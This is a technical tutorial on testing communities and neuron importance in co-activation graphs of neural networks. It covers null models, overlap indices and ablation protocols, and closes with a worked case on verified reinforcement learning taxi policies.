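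No null model can be assumed reliable without testing. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) tests several null models on correlation tables that keep each node's total correlation but are otherwise as random as possible. With Zalesky's type of null model, these randomized tables still had significant communities for every dataset. With MacMahon and Garlaschelli's strictest null model, none of the five real datasets had significant communities.

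### Calculating a p-value

The calculation is the same for most null models. The analyst first fixes the density, the resolution and the number of Louvain runs, say 20, and takes the best Q of the real graph. The analyst then makes 999 null copies, builds a graph with the same number of edges from each, and takes the best Q of 20 runs on each graph. The null graphs must be searched as hard as the real one because a maximised score will almost always beat the score of a fixed division. If b of the 999 copies score at least as high as the real graph, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000. The z-score is the real Q minus the average null Q, divided by the standard deviation of the null scores.

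The six-neuron graph is small enough to compare with every possible graph instead of random copies. There are 6,435 ways to place seven edges of equal weight among six neurons. In 90 of them, the best division has a modularity of 0.357, and none scores higher, so the p-value is 0.014. But only 54 of these graphs give every neuron the same degree as in the example, and six of those 54 reach 0.357. Against this null model, the p-value is 0.11, so the result is no longer significant.

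The 54 scores have an average of 0.185 and a standard deviation of 0.072, so the z-score is 2.4. On a normal curve this would give a p-value of 0.008, which is more than ten times too small. The best scores of a small graph take only a few values and don't follow a normal curve, so the p-value should come from counting. A z-score also tends to grow with the size of the graph, and it measures the strength of the evidence rather than of the grouping. The difference between the real Q and the null average is easier to interpret as a measure of how strong the grouping is.

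Null models that require new networks take more compute. With 19 untrained networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, so a trained network with a higher modularity score than all of them only just reaches the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Many divisions with nearly the same score

A significant score is a property of the whole graph, and is only weak evidence about which neurons go together. In the ring of 100 filters, moving all five cuts along by one filter gives a different division with exactly the same Q, and there are 20 such divisions.

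Good and colleagues show that this problem gets worse as a graph gets more modular. In a graph with k similar, loosely connected groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k². With 20 groups that is 0.005, and there are at least 524,288 ways to combine the groups, many of which score almost as high as the best. With three groups, as in the CIFAR-10 graph, a merger can lower Q by up to 0.22, so fewer combinations score close to the best. But if the groups have subgroups, exchanging subgroups between them can lower Q even less than merging does. The animal classes look like such a case.

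Repeated Louvain runs reveal only part of this variety. Good and colleagues compared them with runs of simulated annealing on the chemical reaction network of a bacterium. Simulated annealing is a slower search that sometimes accepts a worse division to explore further. The average density of the groups in a division had a standard deviation of 0.095 across the Louvain divisions and 0.223 across the simulated annealing ones. The two largest groups alone accounted for about half of the disagreement between high-scoring divisions.

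Ten runs of Louvain on the CIFAR-10 graph gave identical groups, which shows that the algorithm reliably finds one division of that graph. Other good divisions could still look different, and the groups may not be real, since an algorithm can also return the same groups every time from a graph of noise. Disagreement between runs is more informative, because it proves that the graph supports more than one division.

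Neurons in the same layer often correlate because they process the same signals, so it also helps to score the division by layer and compare it with Louvain's. If the division by layer scored 0.47 and Louvain's scored 0.49, the graph would give little reason to prefer groups based on function to groups based on depth.

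## Comparing groups across classes and conditions

Researchers use "overlap" for two different measures on co-activation graphs. Class overlap is the share of neighboring neurons that two output classes have in common within one graph. Community overlap compares the groups found in two graphs of the same network, such as one built from pictures of cats and one built from pictures of ships. Researchers treat both as evidence of shared processing, but the two measures can be misleading for different reasons.

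### Class overlap and errors

Horta measures class overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of neurons joined to both classes' output neurons divided by the number joined to at least one. If "shirt" and "coat" have 60 neighbors each and share 40 of them, they have 80 different neighbors, so the overlap is 40/80, or 0.5. The coefficient ignores edge weights, and it depends on how many neighbors each class has. A class with 20 neighbors can't have an overlap above 0.2 with a class that has 100.

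Horta compared this overlap with the number of times the network misclassified either class as the other. Across pairs of classes, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.50 for handwritten digits and 0.66 for Fashion-MNIST. He suggests that the shared neurons might cause the mistakes.

The correlations are moderate and rest on only 45 pairs of classes, all that ten classes can form. Each class appears in nine pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the usual significance test doesn't apply. A better test is to shuffle the class names in the table of confusions many times and count how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. There may also have been few confusions. If the networks' reported accuracy of over 97% applies to the 10,000 test pictures, there were fewer than 300 errors, or under seven per pair on average.

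A more serious problem is that classes that look alike would produce the same correlation even if the shared neurons caused no errors. Suppose a hidden neuron responds to sleeves, but its outgoing weights are all zero. Its activation still rises on shirts and coats, so it has edges to both output neurons and adds to their overlap. But it can't cause errors, because its activation doesn't affect the output.

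Part of the overlap also arises because the output neurons of confused classes rise together. If "shirt" and "coat" have a correlation of 0.8, any neuron whose correlation with "shirt" is above 0.82 must have a correlation of at least 0.3 with "coat". That meets the usual threshold, so the neuron is a neighbor of both.

One way to check is to measure how similar the pictures of two classes are, pixel by pixel, and ask how much of the correlation remains once this similarity is taken into account. With r for the correlation between overlap and errors, and a and b for the correlations of pixel similarity with each of them, the remaining partial correlation is

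(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Horta doesn't report a or b, but if both were 0.8, pixel similarity alone would produce a correlation of 0.64. The partial correlation for Fashion-MNIST would then be only (0.66 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.06. A larger partial correlation would be more interesting, but it still wouldn't identify the cause of the errors. The network may confuse shirts with coats because it lacks a good detector for buttons, rather than because of the neurons the classes share. The same caution applies to links between class similarity and errors in language models such as BERT.

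### Four ways to compare groupings

The measured overlap between communities depends on the formula used. Gross and Spieker report overlaps of about 93% to 97% between conditions in their policies but don't name their formula. Counting the neurons that have the same community number in both graphs is unreliable because Louvain numbers communities arbitrarily, so community 1 in the cat graph may correspond to community 3 in the ship graph.

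Matched-label agreement solves this by pairing each community in one graph with at most one community in the other, choosing the pairing that makes the agreement as large as possible, and then counting the neurons that agree. Take the six neurons of the earlier example, and suppose Louvain divides them into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} on cats but into {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} on ships. The numbers of neurons that the groups have in common are:

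| | Ships: {1, 2, 3, 4} | Ships: {5, 6} |
|---|---|---|
| **Cats: {1, 2, 3}** | 3 | 0 |
| **Cats: {4, 5, 6}** | 1 | 2 |

The best pairing follows the diagonal. Five of the six neurons agree, so the matched-label agreement is 83%.

The adjusted Rand index looks at pairs of neurons instead, which removes the need to match labels. Let S be the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, A and B the numbers of pairs that are together in the first and in the second, and T the number of all pairs. Then

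ARI = (S − AB/T) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/T)

Here T is 15. The cat grouping puts 6 pairs together and the ship grouping 7, and 4 pairs are together in both. The number expected by chance is 6 × 7/15, or 2.8. The index is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. A value of 1 means identical groupings, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and negative values mean less.

The two scores differ so much because only the second subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If someone kept the cat grouping and picked the two neurons of the small ship group at random, the agreement would be 83% in 40% of cases and 50% in the rest, an average of 63%.

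The unadjusted Rand index is the share of pairs that both groupings put together or both put apart. In this example it is 10/15, or 0.67. With many groups it is almost always high, because most pairs are apart in both groupings. Two unrelated divisions of a large graph into 20 equal groups have a Rand index of about 0.9.

Adjusted mutual information starts from how much a neuron's group in one graph reveals about its group in the other. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

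H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

where p is the share of neurons in each group. The cat grouping has an entropy of 1 bit and the ship grouping 0.918. The four cells of the table, treated as groups, have 1.459. The mutual information is the sum of the first two minus the third, or 0.459 bits. Random groups of the same sizes would have 0.184 bits on average. Subtracting this from both the score and its maximum gives an adjusted value of 0.36, if the maximum is the average of the two entropies. Other definitions of the maximum give 0.34 to 0.38, so a study should report which one it used.

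Variation of information adds the uncertainty that remains about each grouping when the other is known. It equals H(A) + H(B) minus twice the mutual information, and is 0 for identical groupings. For the two groupings of six neurons, it is exactly 1 bit. It behaves like a distance, which makes it convenient for comparing many graphs at once, but it has no correction for chance. Two unrelated divisions of a large graph, each into groups of 90% and 10%, have a variation of information of 0.94 bits, so they count as closer than the two groupings of six neurons, which do have something in common.

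Even the adjusted scores depend on what counts as a random grouping. The usual model keeps the number and sizes of the groups and shuffles the neurons among them. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (Gates and Ahn, 2017) derives corrections for two alternatives. One fixes only the number of groups, and the other treats every possible division as equally likely. For the six neurons, the adjusted Rand index is 0.32 under the usual model, 0.33 with only the number fixed, and 0.13 if all 203 divisions are equally likely. Gates and Ahn argue that researchers should justify the model they choose for their own case. The usual model isn't an exact fit for Louvain, which fixes neither the number nor the sizes of the groups, but it is a reasonable default because many of the 203 divisions are ones Louvain would rarely return.

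### How much agreement chance produces

In a large graph, chance agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose two unrelated divisions each put 90% of the neurons in one group and 10% in another. A neuron is in the large group both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and in the small group both times with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. The two divisions therefore agree on 82% of the neurons. Other group sizes give other levels:

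| Sizes of the groups in both divisions | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| Ten groups of 10% | 10% |
| 50% and 50% | 50% |
| 70% and 30% | 58% |
| 90% and 10% | 82% |
| 98% and 2% | 96% |

A matched-label agreement percentage is almost impossible to interpret without the group sizes. For example, if two graphs each divide the same 100 neurons into groups of 90 and 10, and the two small groups share only five neurons, the agreement is 90% even though half of the small group has changed. The adjusted Rand index is 0.39.

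If a paper gives the modularity but not the group sizes, a reader can still estimate an upper limit. The part that modularity subtracts is the sum of the squared degree shares, where a community's degree share is its part of the total weighted degree. The share of edge weight inside communities can't exceed 1, so

Σ (degree share)² ≤ 1 − Q

If each community's share of the neurons equals its share of the total degree, the left side is also the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated divisions with these group sizes, so that agreement can't exceed 1 − Q. If the two divisions have different group sizes and modularities Q₁ and Q₂, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit of √((1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)). With a modularity of 0.25 in both graphs, chance could account for an agreement of up to 75%, but not 95%.

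This limit can fail when its assumptions don't hold. Suppose ten tightly connected neurons have half of the total weighted degree and 90 loosely connected ones have the other half. If nearly all edges are inside the two groups, Q is close to 0.5 and the limit is about 50%. But the groups contain 10% and 90% of the neurons, so two unrelated divisions with these sizes would agree on 82% of the neurons. Negative edge weights can also break the limit, because the share of edge weight inside communities can then exceed 1.

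In tiny graphs, choosing the best pairing of labels also adds some chance agreement. Two random divisions of six neurons into groups of three agree on 70% of the neurons on average, although the limit for the six-neuron graph would be 64%. Anyone who has the groupings can calculate the chance level from the group sizes, or measure it by shuffling the labels.

A neuron without edges forms its own community, so one that is silent in both conditions counts as a perfect match. A study can avoid this by scoring only the neurons that have edges in both graphs, but it should also report how many it left out.

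### Two halves of the same condition

Agreement above chance between the two groupings is weak evidence that the network handles the two conditions similarly. The same weights produce both graphs, so the groupings should be similar even if the network handles the conditions quite differently. In the toy network, for example, neurons B and C correlate perfectly on any inputs that make A vary. A large network has many pairs of neurons that receive similar signals through similar weights, and these pairs tend to be grouped together in every graph.

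Sampling noise lowers the measured overlap, because even two graphs built from different pictures of cats will not have exactly the same groups. An overlap of 0.8 between cats and ships could therefore be as high as the overlap between two such cat graphs, or well below it.

The overlap between two conditions should be judged against the overlap between two random halves of the same condition. With 1,000 pictures of cats and 1,000 of ships, a researcher would split each set into halves of 500 and build a graph from each half, using the same density, resolution and number of Louvain runs. Comparing the two cat graphs, and then the two ship graphs, gives the overlap within each condition, while comparing each cat graph with each ship graph gives the overlap between conditions. Averaging over perhaps 100 random splits keeps the result from depending on a single split. If one condition has fewer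 inputs, all four graphs should use as many inputs as half of that smaller set.

These made-up adjusted Rand indices show three possible results:

| Within cats | Within ships | Between cats and ships | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | No detectable difference in grouping |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.45 | The grouping differs between conditions |
| 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.45 | The graphs are too noisy to tell |

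The overlap between cats and ships is 0.45 in both the second and third rows, but only the second row is evidence of a difference. All three values could be far above chance, so an adjusted index alone would not distinguish these cases.

To test whether a gap is larger than expected by chance, one can shuffle the condition labels of the inputs and repeat the comparison, as in the permutation test for modularity. But the shuffled sets mix cats and ships, which creates edges between neurons that merely prefer the same condition, like J and K in the earlier example. These edges appear in all the shuffled graphs and can make them more alike than the real ones. Subtracting each neuron's average for each condition before shuffling prevents this.

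### What high and low overlap can support

If the groups overlap as much between conditions as within them, that supports the claim that neurons that vary together on cats also vary together on ships, but only at this resolution and with this many inputs. The resolution matters because three large groups can stay the same while many correlations inside them change. Comparing the edge weights of the two graphs pair by pair would reveal such changes.

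Groups can overlap heavily across two classes or conditions even when the network uses different neurons for each. Suppose one group of neurons responds to texture and another to outline, and the neurons in each group vary together on every kind of picture. Later neurons let only the texture signal through on cats and only the outline signal through on ships. A network that replaces negative sums with zero can do this by adding a large negative input to the path being blocked. The groupings for cats and ships are then identical, although the network's answer depends on a different group for each.

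If the groups within each condition are stable, low overlap between conditions supports the claim that the correlations differ. The correlations can differ even if the network processes both conditions in the same way. On pictures of cars, the activations of a wheel filter and a window filter rise and fall together, because both depend on how much of the picture the car fills. On street scenes with houses and bicycles, wheels and windows can vary separately. The two filters may therefore be in the same community for the car pictures and in different communities for the street scenes, although each filter has the same role in both sets.

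Brain research has a similar problem. Computational theory has shown that many different networks can produce the same pattern of activity, but neuroscientists commonly assume that two tasks use the same networks if they activate the same brain areas in the same way (Rasero, 2023).

### Neurons that respond alike but act differently

Shared processing requires the same neurons to play the same role, and a neuron's role includes its effect on the output, which correlations between activations don't measure. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) tested how much this matters by grouping the same neurons with two kinds of similarity measures. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, while downstream measures compare how they affect the network's output or its training error.

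Their upstream measure closest to a co-activation graph is the absolute correlation between two neurons' activations. One of the downstream measures uses the change in each output caused by a small change in each neuron. It multiplies the two neurons' effects on each output, sums the products over all outputs, averages over the inputs and takes the absolute value.

Correlation and downstream similarity can give different results for the same pair of neurons. For example, suppose neurons P and R have the same activation on every picture, but P connects only to "shirt" and R only to "coat", both with a strength of 1. Their correlation is 1, but their downstream similarity is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1, or 0. A third neuron, S, fires only on pictures where P is silent and connects only to "shirt", with a strength of 1. P and S have a negative correlation, but their downstream similarity is 1. A co-activation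 graph would include an edge between P and R but not between P and S.

Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. They measured similarity between neurons in eight ways, four upstream and four downstream, and for each measure searched for the grouping of each layer with the highest modularity. The upstream groupings usually agreed with one another, as did the downstream ones, but the two sets agreed little with each other, although the researchers had expected broadly consistent results. Since each comparison used the same layer of the same network, only the definition of similarity could explain the difference.

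Repeating the analysis on 500 untrained networks showed that agreement among the upstream measures appeared only after training, while much of the agreement among the downstream measures existed before it. Training narrowed the gap between the families only slightly. The networks were small and fully connected, and all learned the same simple task, so the size of the gap may differ in larger image networks. The finding is still directly relevant to co-activation graphs, because their communities are upstream groups.

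Groups can also be stable merely because neurons are redundant. In the experiment, dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, raised modularity more than the other two methods tested, which penalize large weights. Lange and colleagues attribute this to dropout making neurons in a group behave like near-copies of one another. Near-copies will correlate on almost any inputs, so this redundancy alone could give a network trained with dropout a high community overlap between conditions.

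A stronger comparison would group the neurons twice for each condition, once by the correlation of their activations and once by their effect on the output. It would then compare each grouping's overlap between conditions with its overlap between random halves of the data. If only the correlation-based groups overlapped as much between conditions as between random halves, the same neurons would vary together in both conditions but affect the output differently. If both kinds of groups did, shared processing would be more plausible. The measures of effect on the output still describe only very small changes in activation, whose effect can differ greatly from that of switching a neuron off.

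## Testing the results by removing neurons and groups

The sleeve neuron from the clothing example could have one of the highest PageRank scores in its graph, but removing it would not change any predictions because its outgoing weights are all zero. To find out whether the network depends on a neuron, a researcher has to intervene. The simplest way is ablation, which means removing the neuron and checking what the network gets wrong without it.

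### Removing neurons in order of their scores

Horta and colleagues calculated every node's score, removed the highest-scoring neuron from both the network and the graph, measured the accuracy, and repeated these steps. They also ran the test by removing the lowest-scoring neuron each time, and they used both PageRank and weighted degree as scores. In his thesis, Horta says he removed a neuron by setting its weights and bias (a constant added to the weighted sum of its inputs) to zero.

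| Network | PageRank | Weighted degree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | High-scoring neurons matter more | High-scoring neurons matter more |
| Fashion-MNIST | High-scoring neurons matter more | Low-scoring neurons matter more |
| Handwritten digits | High-scoring neurons matter more | Little difference |

Removing neurons with high PageRank strongly reduced accuracy on all three datasets, while accuracy stayed stable for longer when the team removed the lowest-ranked neurons first. The paper describes these accuracy curves in words and doesn't give values for particular points.

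The procedure does not include removing neurons in random order, which makes the result harder to interpret. Every curve starts at the accuracy of the full network, 94.43% for CIFAR-10, and must end near the 10% expected from guessing. If accuracy were 40% after removing the 200 highest-ranked neurons, 93% after removing the 200 lowest-ranked, and also 40% after removing 200 at random, PageRank would be good at finding dispensable neurons but no better than chance at finding important ones. Part of the stability when low-ranked neurons are removed may be automatic, because a neuron that never fires has no edges and so gets the lowest possible score, and setting its output to zero changes nothing.

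### Why PageRank and degree could disagree

On an undirected graph, PageRank is usually close to weighted degree. If both rankings had nearly the same neurons at the top, removing those neurons should have done nearly the same damage, so the opposite results on Fashion-MNIST are odd.

The removal procedure may be part of the reason. The order of the steps suggests that Horta and colleagues recalculated the scores after deleting each neuron from the graph, and the two rankings can start to differ as the graph breaks up. In the six-neuron graph, neurons 3 and 4 tie for first on both scores. Removing neuron 3 leaves neurons 1 and 2 joined only to each other, and neurons 4, 5 and 6 as a separate triangle. All five then have a PageRank of 0.2, so PageRank no longer distinguishes between them, but weighted degree ranks the triangle's neurons (1.2 each) above the other two (0.6 each).

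Alternatively, the Fashion-MNIST graph may contain a dense group of near-duplicate neurons with few edges to the rest of the graph. Weighted degree would rank the whole group at the top, though the network might still perform well without many of these neurons. PageRank would rank them lower, because its random walker rarely enters such a group.

The reversal could also have occurred by chance in the one network tested. Repeating the experiment on several networks and reporting the rank correlation between the two rankings at each stage would help separate these explanations. Until then, the results are encouraging for PageRank but don't establish that it is generally better than weighted degree.

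### Switching neurons on

Horta also tried the reverse test on the two smaller networks. For each class, he found the hidden neurons most strongly correlated with its output neuron, activated them by hand and checked whether the network predicted that class. He took them from the first fully connected layer after the convolutional layers, a layer he describes as not directly connected to the output.

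Activating the top seven neurons gave the expected prediction for every Fashion-MNIST class and 80% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 10% for a random choice among ten classes. The sleeve neuron could not contribute to this result, so at least some of the strongly correlated neurons do push the network toward their class.

The test only concerns edges to output neurons, so it doesn't directly support PageRank, which ranks neurons by their place in the whole graph. It also puts the network in an artificial state. Real pictures activate neurons across the whole layer, including some that are evidence for other classes, and seven neurons that can produce an answer on their own may add little when the others are active too. Horta points out that the neurons left inactive can strongly affect the prediction.

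### Selectivity is a poor guide to importance

Earlier experiments on single neurons also give reason for caution. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured selectivity as

(highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

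A neuron with an average activation of 6 on ships and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4/8, or 0.5. The team switched off units one at a time and measured how much the network's error increased on test data. In a network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In networks for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to increase the error less.

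Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selectivity also increased with depth, while removing filters from early layers did more damage. Comparing neurons across all layers can therefore mix up the effects of a neuron's properties with the effects of its layer. The same problem applies to PageRank, since wide layers tend to get higher scores.

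A hidden neuron with a strong edge to only one output neuron is usually selective for that output's class, so these results are relevant to the edges that Horta tested. They don't contradict his experiment, because a neuron can make the network more likely to choose "ship" and still be dispensable if other neurons do the same.

### Are central neurons redundant?

One objection to ranking neurons by centrality is that a high score can be a sign of redundancy, as with the exact copy of neuron 1.

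In a made-up network that recognizes ships, neurons X and Y are exact copies and fire on the 90% of ship pictures that show a large hull. Either one is enough for the network to answer "ship". Neuron T fires on the remaining 10%, and no other neuron can replace it. X and Y are central in the graph because they correlate with each other and with other neurons that respond to hulls, while T has few edges.

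| Neurons removed | Ships missed |
|---|---|
| X | 0% |
| Y | 0% |
| T | 10% |
| X and Y | 90% |

Removing one neuron at a time makes T look like the most important of the three, but removing neurons in order of score makes X and Y look more important, because they have similar scores and are removed one after the other.

The damage from removing high-PageRank neurons is a partial reply to the objection. If the central neurons carried nothing the network needed, it should have survived their removal. But the experiment tests many central neurons together, so each of them could still be replaceable, like X and Y. (Recalculating the scores after each removal makes only a small difference when neurons have dozens of edges, since Y loses just one of them when X goes.)

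Morcos and colleagues found behavior consistent with such copies in networks trained with dropout. They reasoned that a network could copy information to just enough neurons to withstand the dropout rate. Networks trained at rates of 10% to 30% lost little training accuracy until the share of removed neurons reached that rate. Beyond that rate, networks that had learned random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels.

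A researcher can test a given neuron with three separate removals: the neuron alone, its close correlates without it (for example, those with a correlation above 0.95), and the neuron together with those correlates. Each removal is compared with removing random sets of the same size. If only the third does more damage than the random removals, the neurons carry something the network needs and can substitute for one another. If removing the neuron alone does more damage, it has a role that its correlates can't fill. If removing them all together does no more damage, their centrality doesn't indicate that they are important.

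The answer also affects pruning, which is removing neurons to make a network smaller. Horta and colleagues suggest removing neurons with low PageRank, because deleting many of them caused only a minor loss of accuracy. In the ship example, this would remove T, and the network would miss a tenth of the ships. Removing one of the two central copies instead would not reduce accuracy.

### Removing whole groups

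Removing a whole group avoids part of the redundancy problem, because near-copies tend to fall into the same group. Daniel Filan, Shlomi Hod and colleagues removed groups from a Fashion-MNIST network in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early paper that they later replaced with two others. The network had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The groups came from the network's connection weights, not from correlations, and the team divided each one by layer. They compared the damage from each group with that from 100 random sets of the same size in the same layer. Four of the 24 groups show the range:

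| Group | Share of layer | Accuracy lost | Average loss with random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, group 3 | 25% | 18.7 points | 0.4 points |
| Layer 1, group 5 | 32% | 10.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Layer 2, group 2 | 46% | 3.5 points | 0.4 points |
| Layer 4, group 8 | 22% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |

Fourteen of the 24 groups did more damage when removed than any of their random sets, and nine of those lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point. Removing group 3 in the first layer, which contains a quarter of the layer's neurons, did about 50 times as much damage as removing a random quarter, which had little effect. Redundancy within groups could explain this, since removing a random set usually leaves some members of each group in place.

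The team also removed pairs of groups from different layers. Removing group 0 in layer 1 alone lowers the result by 5.5 points, and removing group 2 in layer 2 alone lowers it by 3.5, but removing both lowers it by 20.1, more than twice the sum. Each group seems to limit the damage from losing the other. By contrast, once group 5 in layer 1 has been removed, also removing group 2 in layer 2 causes a further drop of only 0.2 points. The team conjectures that in such cases the later group gets all its useful information from the earlier one.

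Damage to a network can also make it more sensitive to any further removal. After group 2 in layer 3 is removed, removing group 2 in layer 4 causes a further drop of 19.9 points, but this is not significantly larger than the drop from removing random sets of layer 4 neurons at that stage. A second removal therefore has to be compared with random removals from the already damaged network.

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hod, Filan, Stephen Casper and colleagues, provides the closest evidence on groups based on correlations. They used spectral clustering, which sorts nodes into a fixed number of groups, to group neurons by connection weights in one version and by squared Spearman correlations in another. They then compared each group with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer.

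They summarized the results in two ways. The Fisher statistic starts with the share of random sets that did more damage than the group, takes the negative logarithm and averages over all groups. Groups no different from random sets would give 0.98. The effect measure is the average of 2x/(x + m), where x is the damage from a group and m the average damage from its random sets, so a value above 1 means more damage than average. These are the results for groups found in the whole network at once:

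| Network | Fisher, weights | Fisher, correlations | Effect, weights | Effect, correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

All the Fisher statistics are above 0.98, but with either kind of group only two of the five effect measures are above 1. The two measures can differ because the logarithm in the Fisher statistic gives extra weight to exceptional groups. For example, four groups with shares of 0.025, 0.525, 0.825 and 0.925 have a Fisher statistic of 1.15, although three of them do less damage than most random sets. The clustering therefore finds a larger number of highly important groups than chance would, but the typical group is often no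 more important than a random set. Groups based on correlations were not clearly better than groups based on weights, even though computing correlations requires running the network on data.

These groups differ somewhat from Louvain communities. Squaring the correlations also allows strongly negatively correlated neurons to share a group, and splitting the groups by layer makes it impossible to test a whole community. Still, the results give reason not to assume that every community has an important function.

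The study also casts doubt on Horta and colleagues' suggestion that removing the central neurons of the footwear community should hurt classification of "sandal" more than "coat". Hod and colleagues measured how unevenly each removal affected the classes, and removing a group rarely had a more class-specific effect than removing a random set of neurons. However, a single artificial image could often excite a whole group more strongly than a random set, so the groups may correspond to visual features that many classes share.

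A group can also be real but have little effect on accuracy when removed. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports ablations of a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. Two of the network's clusters contain four "fine-tuning" neurons each, and deleting either cluster barely changes the accuracy.

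### A test protocol

A fair test uses one set of pictures to build the graph and choose which neurons to remove, and another to measure the damage from removing them. If both steps use the same pictures, chance patterns in the sample can affect both the ranking and its test. All output neurons should stay in place.

PageRank then has to be compared with other rankings. Weighted degree is the obvious choice, and average activation is another, because removing a neuron with large outputs tends to cause more damage whatever its place in the graph. For filters, the sum of the absolute weights is a useful comparison, since Morcos and colleagues cite earlier work in which it predicted the effect of removal. Ten or more random orders serve as a baseline. One can summarize each curve by its average accuracy over all removals, but the early part should also be compared separately because every curve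 eventually falls to chance.

Each random set should have the same number of neurons from each layer as the set it is compared with. If the top 50 neurons include 40 from layer 2 and 10 from layer 9, every random set should too. Otherwise, a ranking could beat the random sets only because it favors layers where removing any neurons is harmful.

Testing more groups requires more random sets. With n random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). The Holm correction, which guards against false positives in multiple tests, requires the smallest p-value among m groups to be at most 0.05/m. For 16 groups, this takes at least 319 random sets. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) used 320 to test neurons linked to 16 constructs in a language model. By the end of training, removing the neurons for eight of the constructs did more damage than removing any of the random sets, and all eight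 results survived the correction. With 100 random sets and 24 groups, as in the Fashion-MNIST experiment, no single group could pass the corrected test. But only about 0.24 groups would beat all their random sets by chance, so finding 14 is strong evidence for the groups taken together.

Counting how many random sets do less damage than the group is also safer than measuring the group's distance from their average in standard deviations. The same 2026 paper warns that a few random sets include neurons essential to the model, which increases the standard deviation. Suppose removing each of 19 random sets causes a drop of 0.1 points, and removing a twentieth causes a drop of 5. A group whose removal causes a drop of 1 point does more damage than 19 of the 20 sets, but it is only 0.6 standard deviations above their average.

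The results can also depend on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. Zero is a reasonable choice if the neuron usually outputs zero, but it can be disruptive if the neuron always outputs about 5 and later neurons have adjusted to that. Using the neuron's average activation avoids this shift, but the average may be a value the neuron never produces. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 1. Morcos and colleagues found that in CIFAR-10 networks, replacing filters with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. Reporting results for both methods shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice.

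In either case, replacing the activation itself, as Morcos and colleagues did, is better than editing the weights. Many image networks use batch normalization, which subtracts a filter's usual average, divides by its usual spread, then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose a filter has an average of −2 and a spread of 1, and the scale and shift have no effect. Setting its weights and bias to zero makes it output (0 + 2)/1 = 2 on every picture, so the filter is permanently on instead of off.

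To test for shared processing, a researcher can remove the same group and measure the damage in both conditions. For the earlier network that used only its texture group for cats and only its outline group for ships, removal might give these made-up results:

| Group removed | Accuracy lost on cats | Accuracy lost on ships |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 30 points | 2 points |
| Outline | 3 points | 28 points |
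| Random sets, average | 2 points | 2 points |

Removing the texture group lowers accuracy by 28 points more on cats than on ships. One can test this gap by calculating the same difference for every random set and counting how many are at least as large. Comparing the two drops directly would be misleading if one class were harder and lost more accuracy whichever neurons were removed.

A researcher who replaces activations with averages also has to choose which average to use. Neuron J from the earlier example averages 2 on cats, 6 on ships and 4 overall. Replacing its activation with 4 everywhere removes the difference between cats and ships, while using 2 for cats and 6 for ships removes only the variation within each condition. Separate averages are a better match for groups found in separate graphs, because those groups also come from variation within each condition.

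If removing a group does similar and unusually large damage to performance on cats and ships, the network depends on the group for both. This doesn't show what the group does, because removing basic edge detectors would hurt performance on almost every class. The case for shared processing is much stronger if the removal also changes the activations of the same later neurons in the same direction for both classes.

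## A worked case: reinforcement learning policies checked for safety

Gross and Spieker used community overlap to argue that the same regions of a network trained to drive a simulated taxi handle two different goals. They also checked their PageRank results by removing the highest-ranked input features. Their experiments cover nearly every step of the method and are small enough for a reader to check much of the reasoning by hand.

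### From a trained policy to sets of states

A state describes an agent's situation at one moment as a list of numbers, called features. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state. Here the policy is a neural network that outputs a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now. Model checking calculates the exact probability of an event, such as running out of fuel, from a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings.

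The taxi has to take passengers to their destinations before its fuel runs out. Its features include its position, the passenger's location and destination, the fuel level, whether a passenger is on board, and the number of jobs done. It can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger, or drop one off. The first passenger's location and destination are fixed. For later passengers, the simulation draws both at random from four places.

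*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced the tool that collects the states and connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. Starting from the initial state, the tool runs the policy to get an action, adds to the set every state that this action can lead to, and does the same from each new state. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives the full procedure. The tool does not continue from a state that is already in the set or is irrelevant to the property being checked. For example, if the property is finishing one job, states after the first drop-off are irrelevant.

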